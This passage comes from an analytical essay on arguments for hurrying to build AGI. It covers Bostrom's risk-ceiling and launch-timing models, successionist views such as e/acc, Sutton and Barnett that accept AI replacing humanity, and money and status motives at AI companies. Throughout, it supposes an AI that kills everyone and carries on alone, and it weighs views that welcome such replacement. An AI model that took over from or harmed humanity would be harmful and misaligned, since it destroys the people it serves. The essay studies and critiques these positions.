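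In the calculation so far, a year of life in the thirty-fifth century counts as much as next year. Most people don't think like that, so he adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life three decades from now worth about 40% of one today. He also allows for risk aversion, γ, which here describes how extra years of life lose value, rather than extra wealth as in the growth models. Health economists' estimates imply values between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26. Someone with that γ would want at least a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life before accepting a gamble in which they would otherwise die at once.

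Applying his formulas gives these ceilings:

| Assumptions | Success gives 1,400 more years | Success gives 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after AGI | 72% | 58% |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 61% | 47% |

The discount rate alone cuts the 97% ceiling on acceptable risk by more than half. Most of the increase after that depends on the assumption that life would be twice as good after AGI. In the last row, replacing 1,400 years of life with 60 lowers the ceiling by only 14 percentage points, so the argument there is mostly about living better rather than longer.

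Ben's own ceiling of 60% looks fairly moderate next to these numbers. With 15 years left instead of 40, he could accept up to 74% under the assumptions in the last row.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Launching later is a more realistic alternative than never launching. Suppose safety research removes a fixed share, g, of the remaining risk each year. If r = −ln(1 − g) and the risk today is p₀, the risk after t years is p₀ × e^(−rt). Bostrom calculates the expected years of life from launching at time t as

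(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)).

If this comes out negative, people should launch at once.

For example, suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives people 700 more years on average. If they wait 9.4 years, about a fifth of them die in the meantime, but the risk drops to 19% and the average rises to roughly 910 years. After that, waiting another year lowers the average.

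The second column of the table shows how low the risk should be at launch, and the other columns show how long it takes to reach that level.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk is 5% now | 20% now | 50% now | 95% now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
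| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, but a reader pointed out that this doesn't match his formula.)

Under this model, people should accept the most risk when safety research hardly works. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, they should launch at a risk of 69%, because they would die of old age before it fell much further. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it falls to 3.4%. Someone who uses this model to argue for haste therefore needs to be pessimistic about safety research, which is hard to reconcile with expecting the AI to turn out well.

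Some refinements lengthen the best wait and others shorten it. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. Assuming life after AGI is twice as good removes the wait, and adding γ = 0.26 raises it to 1.1 years. At the same rates, even an infinitely good life after AGI would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below about 34%.

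A bigger problem is that the model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This gives people an average of 40 more years, but people mostly survive for decades and then die in old age. The world's 62 million yearly deaths are only about 0.75% of its population. The model's death rate is therefore more than three times too high in the first years of a delay, which matter most when choosing between launching now and launching slightly later.

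If we use the real death rate and let it rise as today's population ages, the best wait in the 20% example is nine or ten years instead of eight months. The correction is smaller with the 3% discount rate, because much of the case against waiting then rests on impatience. But the argument from daily deaths doesn't rely on impatience, and with actual death rates it supports a much longer delay than Bostrom's table suggests.

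### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom's later models drop the assumption that safety research advances steadily. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once a company has built AGI but hasn't yet put it into general use, researchers can examine the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of progress then, followed by slower gains once the easier problems are solved.

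In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. With the same discount rate, quality of life and γ as before, the best pause is 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

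This can make it worth getting to AGI sooner and then pausing before launch, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take five years, and safety work in the meantime would reduce a 20% risk by 5% a year. If people waited the five years and then paused for about nine months, they would launch at a risk of 9.4%. In the model, it is better to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which adds about one percentage point of risk but brings the benefits four and a half years earlier.

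Ben likes the first half of that slogan, but it depends on the second. If the companies hurry and then skip the pause, they launch at a 20% risk. A company that has just won a race would be tempted to skip the pause because its rivals are close behind. Bostrom says the leader is only a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would use up its whole lead. He also assumes that hurrying to build AGI doesn't raise its initial risk.

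He considers three kinds of pause. The leading company could use its lead to work on safety, which needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government could impose a moratorium, but might exempt its military. An international ban could close that loophole, but he thinks it would be the most likely to become permanent. The first kind worries him least, but it is also the most likely to be cut short by competition.

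Tests could help people decide how long to pause. In another version of the model, researchers don't know the risk, and each test's chance of failing equals that risk. In a scenario where AGI is five years away, adding these tests lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, the tests let people launch sooner.

But such tests mainly catch terrible systems. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five, and three in a row about half the time.

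### Who gains from haste and who gains from waiting

The best launch date for Ben is earlier than the best one for his thirty-five-year-old daughter. An American man of sixty-eight has about a 2% chance of dying within a year, compared with roughly 0.1% for a woman of thirty-five. Suppose the risk from AI is 30% and falls by 10% a year. In the model, with those death rates rising with age, Ben should want to wait about four years and his daughter about twenty. So even Ben shouldn't want an immediate launch if safety research is reducing the risk that quickly. Someone with a year to live should want an immediate launch unless the risk is above about 90%.

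Bostrom argues that poor people also tend to gain from faster AI development, because they have less to lose from a bad outcome and more to gain from a good one. Although poor countries have younger populations, he finds that their people have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor launching AI earlier.

This depends on poor people getting the treatment. One of Bostrom's readers asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average remaining life would then rise by about four hours. If one person in ten got it, the average would still rise enough to give a ceiling of 77%, but the other nine in ten would have taken the risk without getting the treatment.

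People also disagree about which age group is worse off. One view is that about seventy years make a full life, so dying sooner is bad but living far longer adds little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a risky launch, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom thinks people find this plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so most evidently still valued living longer.

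Bostrom also considers that Ben might accept a later date for his daughter's sake, while she might accept an earlier one for his. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, but that seems too quick a conclusion about a choice that could kill them both. Many parents would give up their last fifteen years to protect a child's next fifty, and few would want the child to make the opposite trade.

### Whether AI could make people live that long

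Dario Amodei made the best-known case for rapid medical progress in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thought this might prevent or cure most cancers and infectious diseases and double the human lifespan to about 150. In Bostrom's simplest model, living to 150 would give the average person 117 more years instead of 40, so the highest acceptable risk from AI would be about 66%.

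Nothing in biology clearly rules out a lifespan of 150. Bowhead whales, which are mammals like us, can live for more than 200 years. The drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by around 10% in a large 2009 study, even though they were already middle-aged when they first got it. But no human is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Curing individual diseases wouldn't get people anywhere near 1,400 years, so Ben needs a treatment for ageing itself. Ending all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people saved from cancer would soon die of something else.

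Clinical trials could slow such a treatment down, as they did with Moderna's Covid vaccine. Amodei argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need years and thousands of patients to detect an effect. He has a point, because a large effect can be detected sooner. If a treatment halved a yearly death rate of 2.5%, then in a trial with 2,000 people in each group, there should be about 25 deaths among the treated and 50 among the untreated within a year. It would take much longer to learn whether the treatment caused cancer fifteen years later, though someone in Ben's position might not wait to find out.

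AI-designed drugs have so far had encouraging but ordinary results. In June 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease. The company used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily have a different result.

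A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed their first safety trials, which is better than usual. Only ten had reached the second stage, which begins to test whether a drug works, and about 40% of those succeeded, which is about average. AI seems to be making drug discovery faster and the molecules safer, but these results don't show that AI provides a better understanding of disease than people already have, and none of them involved a treatment for ageing.

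Today's drugs are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do, so Ben can reasonably keep some hope. By his argument, even a small chance of much longer life can justify a large risk. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that a successful launch leads to 1,400-year lives, and that people otherwise live as long as they would have anyway. If all years count equally, the highest risk of killing everyone that his argument can justify is still 63%. At a 1% chance it is 25%, so the argument relies heavily on how long those lives would be. In Charles Jones's models, the acceptable risk is also much higher when AI lowers death rates.

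Ben would benefit most from a treatment for ageing that didn't require AGI. Bostrom agrees that this would be a strong reason to wait. He says that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI, since most of them would live to see it. If the death rate fell to that of healthy twenty-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, the best pause in the scenario above with a 50% starting risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. For people with a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause would be 14.9 years.

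One reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusions. Bostrom gave no number in his reply. He said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is another reason to have any pause as late as possible. Ben could support specialised medical AI in the meantime and, if it worked, would no longer need AGI soon.

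### The objections and Bostrom's replies

The surgery comparison is easy to criticize because a heart patient chooses the operation for himself and is the only one who dies if it fails. Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent, which he takes as a sign of an elitist mindset. He demands only a solid majority, since he admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. When a forum reader objected that the model ignored the patient's own wishes, Bostrom answered that we can work out what a choice would do for people without settling who should make it. That is true, but it means Ben can have a reason to campaign for a launch without having the right to impose one.

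Häggström also objects that people care about more than their own health and lifespan. He cares about future generations, for example, and the model gives that concern no weight. One forum reader thought the person-affecting view implied that every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on some slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already act more as if they care about their existing citizens than as if they weigh all possible future ones equally. He thought it useful to work out what each moral view implies, even if the right answer combines several.

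The disagreement is partly about what ordinary people value. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises those who give threats to human existence far more moral weight than other risks. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that people generally didn't see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills most of humanity, but many more did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. People seem to care at least a little about future generations when reminded of them.

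Even a little concern for future generations can change how long people would choose to wait. One of Bostrom's readers recalculated his first timing table for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and their remaining life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch in the recalculated table was at least four years away.

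Another reader found a disturbing consequence of a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His simplest model therefore treats two options as equally good. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die so that the remaining 3% can live that long. Both give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. The reader argued that almost anyone would find the second option monstrous, yet the first is worse if future generations matter at all, because it probably leaves nobody to have children.

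Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that his later models account for some of what it leaves out, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. The reader replied that the later models can still lead to launching at high risks. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the timing formula puts the launch at the point where the risk reaches 32%. The result is much harder to call prudent if that risk is replaced with the certain death of a third of humanity.

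Another objection was that following the model would postpone the launch forever, because the best wait would be just as long each year. That doesn't happen as long as safety research keeps making progress. In the 50% example, the best wait is 9.4 years today and will be 8.4 years a year from now.

A reader predicted that people would quote Bostrom's surgery comparison and slogan to support acceleration and leave out his assumptions, and Bostrom said that was plausible. He writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer isn't enough, because Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis first and leave the impersonal half for later.

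### Whether people want much longer lives

Many people didn't share Ben's hope when Pew surveyed American adults in 2013. In that survey, 56% said they wouldn't want a treatment that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38% said they would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. About two-thirds thought that most other people would want the treatment.

How long people want to live depends a lot on the health they expect to have. In a 2015 survey of 1,000 Americans by Yoni Donner and colleagues, about eight in ten wanted to live to 120 or beyond if they were guaranteed lasting physical and mental health. This supports Bostrom's suspicion that people who reject a longer life often do so because they picture a longer old age.

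Neither survey asked how much risk people would accept in return. Häggström guesses that the average person would find it absurd to be offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse. The nearest polling also suggests caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The question didn't mention a cure for ageing, which might have changed some minds, especially among people Ben's age.

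## Willingness to see AI replace humanity

Hugo thinks advanced AI might kill everyone, himself included, and he still wants companies to build it soon. He would be sorry for the people who died, but if the machines went on to explore the galaxy and discover things no human could understand, he would think history had turned out well. Hugo can accept risks that Ben couldn't, because Ben counts a catastrophe as worth zero and Hugo gives it some value.

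Few people agree with Hugo. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that called his view a niche position in the AI world, though one with influential believers. One is Google co-founder Larry Page. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts that at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

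### Welcoming replacement, accepting it, and denying that it would empty the future

Some people would be glad to see AI replace humanity. In 1989 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he was cheerful about humanity having less than a hundred years left, and he suggested ways to speed up its replacement, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium called "Worthy Successor". He wants an AI so wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide life's future, according to a WIRED article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. This aim gives little reason to hurry, because it would take time to check that the successor was worthy.

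Others accept replacement without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a big AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule over people permanently. He said he didn't prefer this outcome but feared extinction more. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* describes a 2017 blog post in which Altman guessed that humans could either merge with AI or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

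Matthew Barnett takes a more limited position. He thinks human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time, but that the future would still have value because the AI would still be there.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, adds that many people in Silicon Valley want successors who are transformed versions of themselves, such as minds copied from human brains onto computers. Someone who expects to become a machine might call that survival, but could still be horrified by an AI that killed them and continued without them.

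### Land, the e/acc founders and Sutton

The British philosopher Nick Land is the forerunner of the most extreme view. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown" he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He saw capitalism as a process in which people build a superintelligence that replaces them. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who says that Land's ideas "radically diverge" from today's accelerationism. Unlike Land, most modern accelerationists promise that people will benefit.

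The e/acc founders adopted his idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they credit him with it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022. They write that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and ...", so a mind made of chips is as good to them as one made of brain cells. They expect that consciousness will have to move to machines to reach the stars.

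The founders of effective accelerationism argue that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture more energy, that life and intelligence are especially good at this, and that people should therefore help the "will of the universe" along. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* points out that this argument relies on a highly speculative theory by the physicist Jeremy England. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't establish what people should want. One reader of the founders' notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things.

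Richard Sutton, who won computing's highest prize in 2025, argues that succession is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four steps that September:

- Nobody governs the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

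His conclusion covers AI-enhanced humans as well as AI. He says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Patel accepted the four steps of Sutton's argument but didn't find the conclusion comforting. He said that Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton agreed that any change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because it rules out an AI killing eight billion people without their consent. Sutton's argument also gives nobody a reason to hurry. If succession is coming anyway, waiting ten years wouldn't prevent it, and people could use the time to influence what succeeds them.

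### Whether e/acc's founder accepts extinction

Guillaume Verdon is the Canadian physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, and people disagree about what he believes. In December 2023 Mowshowitz wrote that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and that Verdon thinks this would be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw little to debate with Verdon, because they seemed to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it was terrible.

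Several readers disagreed with Mowshowitz and quoted the founders' notes. The founders wrote about spreading consciousness, so Verdon evidently cares about more than machines burning energy. One reader passed on a friend's view that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill people, because he trusts markets to produce AI that is good for humans. Another thought Verdon deliberately hides any real point under irony and jargon.

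Verdon's statements contradict Mowshowitz's account of his forecast. According to Truthdig's article on e/acc, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". In a December 2023 podcast with Fridman (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he predicted that enhanced humans and pure AI would coexist. He compared customers who choose useful AI to the people who bred wolves into dogs. But he also refused to give a probability of catastrophe, saying the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate one. If that is true, he can't know that the probability is near zero.

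Mowshowitz has a better case about Verdon's values. In a 2026 interview, the physicist Stephen Hsu asked Verdon about people who would reject any future without humans, however good the machines were. Verdon said he understood the wish but attributed it to an evolved bias. He measures a civilisation's progress by how much energy it captures and how long it lasts, so one without people could score well. He told Hsu that he wanted humans and AI to live in symbiosis and hoped AI would improve human genes. He also expected some machines to be "completely unanchored from humans", and said he was "at peace with all these paths". He neither predicts human extinction nor calls for it, but by his measure it wouldn't be much of a loss if the machines did well.

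Most people who use the e/acc label probably aren't willing to see AI replace humanity. Mowshowitz estimated that "perhaps roughly 15%" of those who put it in their Twitter profiles endorsed the position he attributed to Verdon. He credited surveys but gave no wording or sample size, so the figure is little better than a guess. The result would depend on whether the surveys asked people if they would accept human extinction or only if they would object to digital minds, since a person could easily accept digital minds and still reject extinction.

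### "Astronomical Waste" and Barnett's reply

The strongest argument against taking risks with extinction comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which begins with an apparent argument for haste. If the stars in our part of the universe could support 10²³ people at a time, each living for a hundred years, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives.

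But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time. On the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even a very small gain in safety therefore outweighs any delay that people are likely to consider.

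Barnett accepts that human extinction from an asteroid could mean losing the whole future, because there might be nobody left to settle the stars. But in his view, an AI that destroyed humanity would survive, build a civilisation of its own and perhaps spread across the galaxy. The loss would be eight billion lives, which is terrible, but not the whole future. He argues that people should weigh those lives against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He also points out that an AI able to kill everyone would have been capable enough to do enormous good.

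Barnett's reply removes an objection to speed but doesn't give a reason to hurry. If an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one, it hardly matters on the impersonal view whether either starts ten years earlier. His reason for hurrying is the good that AI could do for people alive now, and if outcomes are judged by that good, a catastrophe still has zero value.

### Whether an AI civilisation would be worth having

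Barnett's reply fails if the machines feel nothing. Bostrom imagined a world full of wonders with nobody to enjoy them, and called it a Disneyland without children. Barnett thinks this worry assumes, without justification, that biology has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. The e/acc founders aren't worried about unconscious "zombie" intelligence because they say conscious minds would outcompete it. But the best chess programs beat every human, and few people think they feel anything. Even if consciousness was the easiest way for evolution to produce intelligence, engineers may have an easier way that doesn't involve it.

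Nobody can yet settle whether AIs that replaced humanity would be conscious. In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues compared AI systems with several scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' criteria. Conscious machines could also be miserable, in which case filling the galaxy with them would be worse than leaving it empty.

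The machines' aims matter too. Barnett says an AI civilisation could be more or less valuable than ours, so people shouldn't assume it would be less valuable. That might be fair for an AI picked at random, but the AI in this scenario has killed eight billion people. It either had no concern for conscious beings or put something else far above them, which suggests it would also treat the minds it created badly. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people have sometimes built decent societies on land their ancestors took by force. But those conquerors had human needs and feelings, which an AI might lack.

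### Preferring humans, and what a delay could change

Barnett accuses many supporters of a slowdown of caring about the human species as a category while claiming to care impartially about everyone. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in their arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. This objection works only against strict utilitarians, who say that total well-being is all that matters. One of his readers replied that he values human civilisation more than an AI civilisation that killed everybody. He can hold that preference without believing that AIs are worthless, just as a father can feed his own children first without believing that other children are worthless.

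Barnett also compares replacement by AI to each generation replacing the last. But old people die whether or not anyone replaces them, they usually choose to have and raise children, and an AI catastrophe would kill those children too.

His better argument is that nobody can predict the distant future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so he doubts claims about the next billion years. He says that anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future has to show that the delay would improve things permanently, not just postpone the same AI-controlled world. That is a reasonable demand, and the effects of most policies do fade.

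Extinction is an exception because people can't recover from it. The choice of successor might also last, since software can copy itself exactly and an AI in control could keep its original aims for a very long time. *unpicking extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Bostrom's related point about option value, that humanity should put off irreversible changes until it is wiser. If people wait and later decide that AI successors are a good idea, they can still build them.

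### How the ceiling moves with the value of an AI-only future

Suppose Hugo values success with AI at 100, a future without AGI at 90, and a future in which AI has killed everyone and carries on alone at C. If the alternative is never building AGI, the highest probability of catastrophe he would accept is (100 − 90) ÷ (100 − C). The last column compares going ahead now with waiting ten years, after which success would be worth 98 and the probability of catastrophe would be 10%.

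| Value of an AI-only future (C) | Risk ceiling if the alternative is no AGI | Risk ceiling if the alternative is waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −100 (full of suffering) | 5% | 10.9% |
| 0 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 50 | 20% | 13.6% |
| 80 | 50% | 19% |
| 90 | 100% | 28% |
| 100 (as good as a human future) | No limit | No limit |

Counting the machines' value raises Hugo's ceilings much only if he is very confident that the machines would be conscious and would create a good future. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that they would be conscious, and a 20% chance that conscious machines that had killed everyone would create a future as good as ours, C is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10. His ceiling against never building AGI then rises only from 10% to 11.1%, and his ceiling against waiting rises only from 11.8% to 12%.

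In these scores, a ten-year delay reduces the value of success by 2%, which makes sense for someone thinking about the next century. But ten years is one hundred-millionth of Bostrom's billion years. On that timescale, if waiting lowered the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, Hugo should wait unless he thought an AI-only future would be at least 99.99998% as good as a human one.

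## Money, status and group loyalty

Anna, Ben and the others could all defend their reasons in a public debate, but Ivan keeps some of his to himself. He runs an AI company, and when a reporter asks why he is in a hurry, he talks about curing diseases. But he will also be richer and much more famous if his company builds AGI first. His friends all work in AI, he likes being on the side that seems to be winning, and he enjoys annoying people who want to slow AI down.

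Mowshowitz's 2023 list includes two such motives, siding with power and provoking people for fun. It leaves out money and fame, which critics of AI companies often bring up.

### Causes of a belief and reasons for it

A cause of a belief explains how someone came to hold it, while a reason bears on whether it is true. If a drug company pays a doctor to praise a drug, the payment may have caused her opinion, but it doesn't affect whether the drug works. Likewise, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date would be just as right or wrong if he owned shares in every AI company, and the reader who found a mistake in his table did so by checking the arithmetic.

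Motives matter when people can't check an argument and have to take the speaker's word. Suppose Julia, a chemistry teacher, thinks Ivan's AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, there is a 90% chance that Ivan will call it safe. If it is dangerous, there is still an 80% chance that he will, because he has so much money at stake. When he calls it safe, her confidence should rise only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. His motive makes his word very weak evidence that the AI is safe, but it isn't evidence that the AI is dangerous. If he called it dangerous instead, her estimate of the chance that it is dangerous should rise to 67%, because he is twice as likely to say so when it is true.

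People can also acquire a financial stake because of what they already believe. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy will probably want to own part of an AI company. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that economic growth makes humanity safer. That was years before he ran an AI investment fund, so the fund can't explain that opinion.

### How a personal bonus raises the risk ceiling

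Julia and Ivan agree about what AI would do for the world. Both score success at 100 and a future without AGI at 90, and both put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Julia's risk ceiling is 10%, so she wants to stop. Ivan adds 35 points for the money and fame he would gain, which makes success worth 135 to him. His ceiling is therefore 1 − 90 ÷ 135, or 33%, so he wants to continue.

Money probably accounts for little of Ivan's bonus, because he is already rich. Suppose each doubling of a person's wealth is worth five points, which corresponds to a risk aversion (γ) of 1.

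| Person | Wealth if AI succeeds | Value of the bonus | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | Unchanged | 0 | 10% |
| An engineer with $1 million | $16 million | 20 | 25% |
| Ivan, with $10 billion, if he cares only about money | $20 billion | 5 | 14% |
| Ivan, if he also values fame at 30 | $20 billion | 35 | 33% |

The engineer's $15 million raises her ceiling more than Ivan's $10 billion raises his. If γ were 1.5 and her gain were still worth 20 points, his would be worth less than a tenth of a point. So money could strongly motivate an AI company's staff, while ambition may explain more about its leaders. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI and that his pay was enough for health insurance. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei more than commercial incentives do, but his main evidence is weak because it rests on the heroic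 tone of Amodei's January essay.

Fame also makes a race more dangerous, because most of it goes to the winner. Ivan scores success at 135 if his company achieves it and at 100 if a rival does, even if he thinks both companies' AI would be equally good for the world. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, his enmity is 35 ÷ 135, or 0.26. If two such teams know each other's capabilities and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 24%, compared with zero if neither team cared who won.

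### Anthropic's shares and the founders' pledges

OpenAI's founders tried to protect it from the profit motive by giving its board no duty to make money for shareholders. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable equity. The employees may have pressed for his return to protect their shares, out of loyalty to him, or because they thought the board was wrong.

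Anthropic tried a different structure, which it disclosed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its seven co-founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent, has another special share that lets it choose most of the board. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic warned investors this arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

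The structure helps the founders resist investors who want quick profits, but it also gives the founders more power to pursue any ambitions of their own. The trust is a limited check on them. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held a stake worth about $20 billion at the November offering price of $83 a share. That price valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder. The seven sold only 23.65 million shares between them in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. That is about 1.4% of what they held, though they face limits on selling for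 up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of this equity to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that a founder could give away 98% and still help decide how the controlling share votes. If the founders keep the pledge, that will be good evidence that they don't mainly want private luxury. But each would still have about $4 billion, and at a γ of 1, doubling $4 billion is worth as much to its owner as doubling $20 billion, so the pledge doesn't clearly weaken their incentive to make the company grow. It might even strengthen it, since founders who care about their charities have a reason to want more to give.

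### Political spending on both sides

AI's supporters and critics both spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen's firm helped launch, supports light national rules that override state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors.

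Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put the fund's total at $125 million. But the federal filings described in Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* show that its main committee had received about $76 million by October 14, so the larger figure may include unpaid pledges. Brockman reportedly backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

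Public First, which wanted stricter AI rules, ended up outspending its rival, Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Much of Public First's support also comes from the AI industry. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million when Scripps News reported on it, half of it from Anthropic. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), though Anthropic stipulated that its own donations must not go towards elections.

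The two networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, at least 39 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but most of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and many of the 39 would have won anyway. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, lost. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

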